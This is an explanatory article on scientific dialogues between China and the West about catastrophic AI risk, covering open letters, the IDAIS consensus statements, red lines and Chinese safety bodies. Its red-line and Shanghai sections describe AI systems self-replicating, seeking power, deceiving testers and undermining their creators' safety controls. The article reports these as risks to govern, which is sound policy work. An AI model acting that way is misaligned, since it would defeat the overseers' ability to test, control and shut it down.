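# Engaging Chinese scientists and officials on the risks of advanced AI

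## The Chinese audience and the first shared warnings, to 2023

Since 2023, people who fear catastrophe from artificial intelligence have tried to reach Chinese scientists, and through them Chinese officials, with joint statements, private meetings and organisations based in China. They focus on China because Chinese companies build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and because the harms they fear, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes human control, would spread beyond the country where they began. Safety rules that bound only American and European developers would leave much of that danger in place.

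Most of this work happens outside formal diplomacy, in track-two dialogues, where scientists, scholars and former officials from different countries talk without negotiating for their governments. Dialogues that include serving officials are usually called track 1.5. The precedent comes from the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto asking scientists from East and West to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and in 1957 about thirty of them met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conference won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels writes that it helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October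 2023, as a similar exchange.

The comparison is imperfect because by 1957 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and their governments already knew the weapons worked. The AI scientists are warning largely about what future systems might do, so they have to persuade governments that the danger is real before anyone can discuss limits. Much therefore depends on whether the Chinese government will listen to the Chinese participants.

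### How expert advice reaches Chinese leaders

Academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China and often advise senior Communist Party leaders, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), whose *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. University presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals and professors close to the people who set those goals. Research bodies under ministries also give advice. For instance, the China Center for Information Industry Development, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provides the government with research and technical services. Ministries also have advisory committees of outside experts, and one of these committees produced China's first prominent policy text on keeping AI under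 control.

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this layer of Chinese politics the "world of ideas". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also uses the phrase, and starts from the premise that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi Jinping. This leaves room for policy entrepreneurs, meaning experts or officials who promote an idea from inside the system until the government adopts it.

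In AI, an unusual number of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's leading university for science and engineering. Tsinghua was founded with American influence and has long-standing academic partnerships abroad, so its professors tend to know both the foreign debate and Chinese officials. When Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as their counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, they listed a phone number and address at Tsinghua.

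However, a professor whose access and position depend on the party's goodwill has good reason to raise what the party is prepared to hear. It is also hard to tell from outside how much of the advice makes any difference.

### Five people

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, whose undergraduate "Yao Class" has supplied talent to many of China's leading AI start-ups, and he also leads the university's College of AI. His access to government comes mostly from his prestige. In 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. He is the bluntest of the five. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that year, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

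Xue Lan has the clearest official channel. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and he chaired the expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance. At Tsinghua he is dean of Schwarzman College and runs the Institute for AI International Governance. His public remarks focus more on institutions than on catastrophe. In April 2026 he and Zeng Yi spoke in Washington at an event on existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. The Chinese and American speakers issued a joint warning there, according to the Institute for AI International Governance (2026). Xue complained at the event that existing agreements on AI are too fragmented to work well.

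Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, belongs to the same ministry committee and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has done the most to bring the argument to official forums abroad. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI brings a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He has also said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. The memo selects evidence to support the case that China is willing to cooperate, but its quotations are specific. It also quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council, also in July 2023, that mankind must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical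 moments."

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. In 2019 she led the drafting of a set of AI principles that included keeping the technology safe and controllable. That is a milder position than Yao's or Zeng's. Her name is not on the published list for the appeal below that drew the most Chinese support.

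The fifth, Ya-Qin Zhang, was president of the search company Baidu and is founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. His connection to government is the hardest to trace, and he matters more as a convener and a voice from industry. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* names him, Yao and two Western scientists as hosts of the first IDAIS meeting. He signed most of the warnings described below, including the one about extinction.

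### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and in official use it also covers political control of content. A Western researcher who hears that a Chinese company supports AI *anquan* may picture tests for models that deceive their operators or help someone make a nerve agent. A Chinese regulator may think first of a chatbot that discusses democracy in Taiwan. Both can sign a text that commits them to "AI safety", each believing that it addresses their own concern.

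The China Media Project, a research group, cites a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 on what its English version called "AI safety and security". Some Western analysts took the pledge as a sign of convergence. Ten of the companies also contributed to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, released the following March. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions treats Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity. Zhipu AI regularly sends people to international safety meetings. When the China Media Project asked one of the company's chatbots about democratisation in Taiwan, it replied that no such process existed.

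Sheehan reads the ambiguity more hopefully. According to the China Media Project, he argues that official documents have begun to use the term for existential risks as well. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) also cautioned that these concerns remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological advancement. The two readings are compatible, because officials can use a vague word to take up a new concern without announcing a change of policy, and foreigners can mistake the same word for agreement. The only way to find out which has happened is to look at what developers are required to test for.

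In 2021 the committee that Xue chaired published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which called for people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues treat this as the first significant sign of concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese policy. The binding rules of those years instead covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, the labelling of deepfakes in 2022, and generative AI services in 2023. The 2023 rules require providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of the answers. The final version, issued in July 2023, was looser than the draft and gave development and safety equal weight, at a time when the party wanted growth after the pandemic lockdowns.

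The rules could still be useful for other purposes. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that promotes AI safety, pointed out in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that developers already have to register their models and submit a safety self-assessment. If regulators came to worry about AI helping to make biological weapons, they could add that risk to the assessment. Ng's work gives her an interest in this hopeful reading, but the registration and self-assessment requirements do exist.

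### The open letters and who signed them

Chinese people signed each of the main international warnings of the period. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually received 31,810 signatures, including those of Zeng and some other Chinese professionals.

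Zeng's two research centres then surveyed opinion in China. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the results of an anonymous online questionnaire with 566 respondents by 4 April. About 33 per cent supported a pause of some kind, 31 per cent opposed it, and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect. Yet 91 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, including 81 per cent of those who worked on such models. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the sample was not random and nearly everyone in it already knew about large models. But the gap between support for a pause and support for a mandatory framework is large enough to suggest an audience far more open to regulation than to stopping.

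Two months later the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* put the matter in one sentence, placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted over 370 signatories at launch. The three Chinese experts were Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua. By October 2024 the published list had at least nine people with posts in mainland China or at companies operating there. The additions were:

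- Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University
- Hongwei Qin of the AI company SenseTime
- Hongyi Zhang of ByteDance, which owns TikTok
- Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics firm HTC
- Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI

Yao and Xue also co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper warned of possible large-scale misuse and an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems." Co-authorship is better evidence of a person's views than signing a one-sentence statement, because an author has to defend an argument.

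The broadest Chinese participation came in September 2025, with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do or never be able to do. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang all signed. The call's *Individual Signatories* list also includes Zhan, Tse, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Liang Zheng of Xue's institute, and Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Four Chinese organisations also endorsed the call: Huang's academy, Zeng's Beijing institute, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai.

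The Statement on Superintelligence, a shorter and more drastic text, followed a month later. Its signatories want to prohibit building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among them.

The superintelligence statement in particular raised the question of how much signing commits anyone to. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* records the objection of Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, that people were endorsing a ban whose enforcement they would dislike if anyone spelled it out. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of intent is useful because it lets people see how many others share a worry, and that detailed plans can come afterwards. His defence fits the Chinese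 signatures fairly well, since they show that senior scientists at state institutions take the risk seriously and judged it safe to say so alongside foreign signatories. The state broadcaster CGTN reported the red lines appeal in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), and Yao received Xi's letter after he had begun convening the dialogues.

The signatures are much weaker evidence about anyone else. They do not bind the government, and the 2023 survey shows that a signatory's colleagues may disagree. The lists of signatories also overlap heavily. Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhan and Tse are on both the extinction list and the red lines list, so repeated statements reflect a small group more than growing support. Signing required no concession from Z.ai, because the red lines campaign does not endorse any particular red line.

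### Bletchley Park

The Chinese government first signed a shared warning at the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Britain's decision to invite China caused considerable controversy, but British officials judged that a summit on worldwide risks needed China to take part. Singer and colleagues think the decision was useful for reasons that had little to do with the summit's final text. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes there, and Chinese scientists and policymakers saw at first hand a kind of body that some of them soon wanted for themselves. Britain also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, with Zeng on its advisory panel, Ya-Qin Zhang as a senior adviser and Ng among the writers.

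China normally prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, and weeks earlier it had issued its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported a governance body under the UN. It still signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States. The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," from the most capable systems, and agreed that international cooperation was the best way to address risks that cross borders. This was close to what a few Chinese scientists had signed in May, although "catastrophic harm" is softer than "extinction", and the declaration did not limit what any country could build.

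## The scientists' dialogues from Oxford to London, 2023–2026

About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, more than twenty scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, to write their own statement. The four conveners were Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. This was the first of five International Dialogues on AI Safety so far. All four signed the latest statement, in London in April 2026.

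### How a meeting works

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the Oxford meeting with FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. They then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the series since. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI. It is now independent, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

The forum finds a local partner for each meeting. The scientists first discuss the risks, research and possible regulation in private, then draft a statement that participants can sign. They take the text to people with power only afterwards. These were senior officials and company heads in Beijing and Shanghai, and policymakers and former heads of state in Venice. The Chinese meetings were therefore track two during the drafting and closer to track 1.5 at the end, when officials arrived to hear the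 finished text.

| Meeting | Dates | Hosts and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | A shared view of the risks |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
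| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems |
| London (Royal Society) | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Western philanthropists pay for much of this. In 2024 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, gave $580,000 to the forum and a further $500,000 for the dialogues, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513 for its general work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These grants total about $2.7 million. The forum takes no money from AI companies.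 The Chinese partners may have covered some costs, but the known money is Western. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to dismiss the series as a foreign project could cite that, though two of the four conveners are Chinese.

### From Oxford to the Beijing red lines

Not everyone at Oxford signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists nineteen signatories, four of whom worked in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, which was stronger language than governments accepted at Bletchley. They asked governments to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down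 immediately, along with all its copies, but they did not say where those lines should be.

The Beijing meeting supplied a list. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five lines and said they would add more later:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. The signatories would rule out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", whether it makes exact copies or builds new systems of similar or greater ability.
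- Power seeking. Systems must not act in ways that "unduly increase" their own power and influence.
- Help with weapons. Systems must not make anyone substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, and must not breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks. Systems must not be capable of carrying out, on their own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
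- Deception. Systems must not be capable of consistently misleading their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross any of the other lines.

Most of these lines forbid an ability, which testers can look for before a system goes on sale. The line on power seeking forbids an action, so nobody can tell whether a system has gained influence "unduly" until it has acted, and even then they must decide how much influence it should have had. The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because tests for them are of little use if a system can fool the testers.

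To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, though they gave no figures. Developers would bear the burden of showing convincingly that their systems would not cross a line.

The harshest measure would give a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met the common standard. The signatories did not say who would conduct the audit. The measure would be a serious threat to a small country with a few AI exporters. But the leading developers are American and Chinese, so the two governments would have to accept an auditor with the power to shut their own companies out of foreign markets.

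They also repeated a request from Oxford that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Later that month HongJiang Zhang, who had signed both statements, publicly called for 10 or 15 per cent. He compared AI with the nuclear power equipment industry, where he said 95 per cent of research and development spending goes to safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* points out that Ya-Qin Zhang's own proposal was also below a third. Perhaps the signatories asked for a third expecting to get less. People who sign a long consensus text may also not support every number in it, and in that case the more ambitious demands are weaker evidence of Chinese opinion than the list of dangers.

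### What Venice added

Six months later the group met in Venice to work out how to enforce the red lines. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) describes sessions on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. These topics became the three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

Under the proposal on emergency preparedness, each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. Its members would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, drawing up contingency plans and agreeing on tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response decided in advance. The signatories wanted these measures regardless of how soon dangerous systems arrive, so people who disagree about timing could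 still support them.

Under the safety assurance framework, scrutiny would depend on a model's capabilities. An early-warning threshold is a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below it would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories described as a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They wanted more than tests because tests give only a coarse picture of a model. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would confirm that the assumptions in the case still held and shut the model down if someone ran it outside the conditions it was designed for.

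The last proposal was for research on verification. To check a rival's promise about a training run, an inspector would normally need to see models, code and chips that companies and governments treat as secrets. The signatories wanted methods that confirm a claim without exposing everything else, and they mentioned independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. To keep the research independent, they wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund it. Arms control is the obvious model, since trusted verification has let hostile states make specific agreements.

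Verification looks like the most useful of the Venice proposals for relations between the United States and China. Scientists can begin the research before governments agree on a treaty, which would be hard to trust without verification. However, the signatories also wanted states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from strategic competition, and chips are central to that competition.

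### One red line, worked through

The signatories left much undefined in the line against autonomous replication. Read literally, it covers any system able to copy itself without human approval and assistance. An AI agent with permission to manage a company's servers can already copy files, and a model is a set of files. To copy itself, the agent must also be able to reach its own weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how it behaves. That depends partly on the model and partly on the company's security. If the developer has published the weights, security doesn't prevent the agent from getting them. The ban on self-improvement is vaguer still. Developers use AI to write code for later models, and it is unclear whether a manager's general permission counts as "explicit" approval.

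Someone then has to set the early-warning threshold. A tester might divide replication into four steps: obtaining the weights, acquiring computers to run them on, installing a working copy, and keeping it running when people try to remove it. The threshold might be success at any three of these in a test environment. The Venice signatories did not specify such tests, a pass mark, or how many attempts a model should get, which matters because a model that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth try. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with early-warning indicators for self-replication and other dangers, and an accompanying report evaluated 18 models against it. Such thresholds can therefore be written down, but other countries' regulators would still have to accept them.

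If a model passes the threshold, its developer could argue that it still fails at some necessary step. This argument would fit the wording of the red line, which is about ability. The developer could also argue that the model cannot reach the machines that store its weights, but this argument fails once someone steals or publishes the weights. A third argument is that the model has no tendency to copy itself, but a model that can mislead its testers could hide that tendency.

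A quantitative safety case has to show that the probability of failure is below some acceptable level, and the signatories did not name one. Aviation and nuclear engineers can estimate such probabilities from decades of accident records, which AI developers do not have. Two governments could therefore both endorse the red line and still disagree about whether a particular model had crossed it. The red line still has some use, and a more exact text would probably have attracted fewer signatures in 2024.

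### Deception in Shanghai, misuse in London

Deception, the last item on the Beijing list, was central to the Shanghai meeting. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI observes that earlier statements had placed such dangers mostly in the future. The signatories asked developers for safety assurances, and called for more research on systems that are safe by design and for verifiable global red lines on how AI systems behave. The focus on behaviour is a change from Beijing, and may reflect how hard it is to forbid abilities that ordinary progress keeps producing.

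The participants called the result the Shanghai Consensus. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described it as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. The Oxford signatories had already asked for sufficient human control in 2023, so the description is wrong, but it shows that a Chinese business outlet was willing to present the idea as an achievement for Shanghai.

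In London the subject changed again, to cyberattacks. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives the main warning, that within a year people outside government with very little technical capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that had belonged to states. The full text, in English and Chinese, is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories thought some damage was now likely. They wanted governments to harden critical infrastructure, and developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models so the defenders could fix weaknesses before a wider release. For biological risks, which they expected to arrive more slowly, they asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. The declaration mentions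 loss of control only briefly, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The London signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility, whereas the Oxford signatories had written of "leading AI nations".

Rivals can discuss misuse by third parties more easily than loss of control. A government can agree to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists without admitting that its own companies are building something they may be unable to control. It can also use existing arrangements, such as police cooperation and sharing information about software flaws. Loss of control would probably originate with a leading developer in one of the two countries, and addressing it may mean limiting what that developer builds.

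Others have also settled on misuse as common ground. Drawing on seven years of a separate track-two dialogue, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as shared concerns in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts in September 2026 saw similar room for cooperation on cybersecurity. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also mentions potential threats to critical infrastructure from frontier AI.

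In the London text, the signatories still asked for measures that companies would dislike. They wanted a legal compact to include testing and delayed release for models above certain cyber capabilities, especially open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. Xue Lan and HongJiang Zhang had both spoken in favour of open-source development in 2024, so this was a difficult point for the Chinese side.

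The text also leaves out what the two governments do to each other, which is the hardest part of cybersecurity between the two countries. The English and Chinese versions even define a non-state actor differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese footnote covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacking group working for a state would arguably fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

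### Who signed, and how officials responded

The core of the group has hardly changed. Yao and Bengio have signed all five statements, and the four people from Chinese institutions who signed at Oxford all signed again in Beijing and Venice. The wider group grew quickly. Concordia AI counted 24 signatories in Beijing, and roughly half were from mainland China. They included Fu Ying, whose public position had been milder than Yao's; Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice. Fu signed again in Shanghai, along with more researchers from the laboratory and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. British government officials signed in Beijing, but the Chinese signatories there were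 academics, business people and one retired diplomat.

The claim that serving Chinese officials welcomed the result comes from the organisers. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), published by FAR.AI, officials who met the scientists in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". FAR.AI names one of the company heads present, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, but none of the officials. The officials would probably have been polite to such eminent scientists whatever they thought of the red lines.

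The evidence of access is better for Shanghai, because the government published its own account. On 24 July 2025, while the dialogue was under way, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, who was apparently on his first visit to China. Chen belongs to the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents Hinton and the other guests as experts attending the World AI Conference, and reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and also spoke of governance. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology, Long Teng, and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with both men but notes that the official accounts do not specify which risks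 they discussed. The scientists therefore reached people near the top of the system, but there is no public sign that those people endorsed any particular proposal.

Ya-Qin Zhang, a convener of the series, went further. He said in FAR.AI's report on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy, but he gave no example. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, provides a verifiable use by citing the Oxford and Beijing statements, though this does not show that they influenced Chinese regulation.

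A sceptic could also object, with considerable justification, that the organisers invited people who already agreed with them. Several participants had signed earlier warnings, and the organisers sign the statements themselves, as Heide and Gleave did at Oxford. As with the open letters, the participants' agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general think.

The best reply is that the dialogues were meant to find out whether influential people from rival countries could agree on a detailed text, not to survey opinion. A meeting full of opponents would not have produced such a text. The participants were also not all known to share the concerns about AI risk. Some of those at Oxford did not sign, and Concordia AI notes that Zhang Peng and Li Hang had not expressed major concerns about frontier AI before they signed in Beijing. Their signatures are more informative than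 another one from Yao, although the statement did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to any specific safety measure.

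## Safety organisations and official policy inside China, 2023–2026

Each dialogue lasted a few days. Between meetings, people who live and work in China, including the staff of Concordia AI, explained AI risk to Chinese companies and officials.

### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise whose stated purpose is to guide the governance of AI "for a long and flourishing future". He has signed several of the joint warnings, including the Shanghai Consensus. The organisation publishes free research and also offers consulting, and at least one developer has paid it for an evaluation. Other funding for safety work outside Chinese universities is hard to trace. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that broad donation figures do not show how much reaches independent researchers.

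Concordia AI explains Chinese policy to foreigners in an English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and in a yearly report on the state of AI safety in the country. It released the 2026 edition of the report on 14 July with an interactive website. By its count, Chinese researchers produced 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia, which has some interest in showing that safety work there is growing. But it also publishes figures that show little growth, such as its count of 16 forums on safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, against 15 the year before.

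Its most technical work is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that also trains its own models. The framework covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each danger has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. If a model falls between the two lines, they should strengthen its safeguards and restrict its use. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests, held in 2025.

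The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks the same kind of danger over time. It gives Chinese and foreign models a Risk Index in each of four domains. The index weighs a model's capabilities against how safely it behaves, so a very capable model can still have a low index, as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models consistently did. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over one year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

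The 2026 results are worse. In May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests could explain part of such a large increase, so it may not be comparable with the earlier percentages.

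In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to the report, Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. This is unusual in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 models had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

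Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang spoke at Concordia's forum during the 2024 Shanghai conference, and Bengio returned in 2026 to discuss open-weight models and self-improving AI with Xue Lan and others. In 2025 Concordia worked with the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford researchers and two Tsinghua centres to run a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination.

A foreign group would struggle to get this kind of access. Concordia can write a framework with a state-backed laboratory, host foreigners at China's main AI conference and test a model at its developer's request. But it cannot make a company hand over a model before release, or stop the release if the results are bad. Even the Shanghai AI Laboratory may lack that power. Paul Triolo, in his contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), found little public evidence that the laboratory has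 legal authority to demand early access to other developers' models.

An organisation that depends on official goodwill also faces a political limit, since it could hardly campaign against the political requirements in China's AI standards. Those requirements are growing, according to research cited in *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) by the human rights group HRIC.

### A safety institute without a laboratory

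CnAISDA grew out of a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, brought up safety institutes, and several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have one. Singer and colleagues report that in July the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity but did not specify which AI risks it covered. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official then called in *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology", which was closer to what the scientists wanted.

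Several groups competed for the role over the following months. Institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed the United Nations a slide with a name very close to the one eventually chosen. The government avoided choosing a single group by backing a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry.

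The CnAISDA network launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Some accounts date it to June 2025, when Singer and colleagues published their study of it. They found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at launch, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first.

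Official support became clearer in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng said publicly that the network had government backing. Huo heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. The network still mostly holds meetings. At the 2026 conference it organised a closed-door evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

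### What officials said and what they required

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, pledged to have safety teams, test their models and disclose more about those models. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry wrote the pledge. It was a domestic version of one made at a summit in Seoul that May, when developers from several countries promised to say in advance what level of risk would make them act. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledge at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

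A July 2025 revision added "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" without defining those risks. Concordia AI counted five new signatories, while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Both sets of promises are voluntary. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

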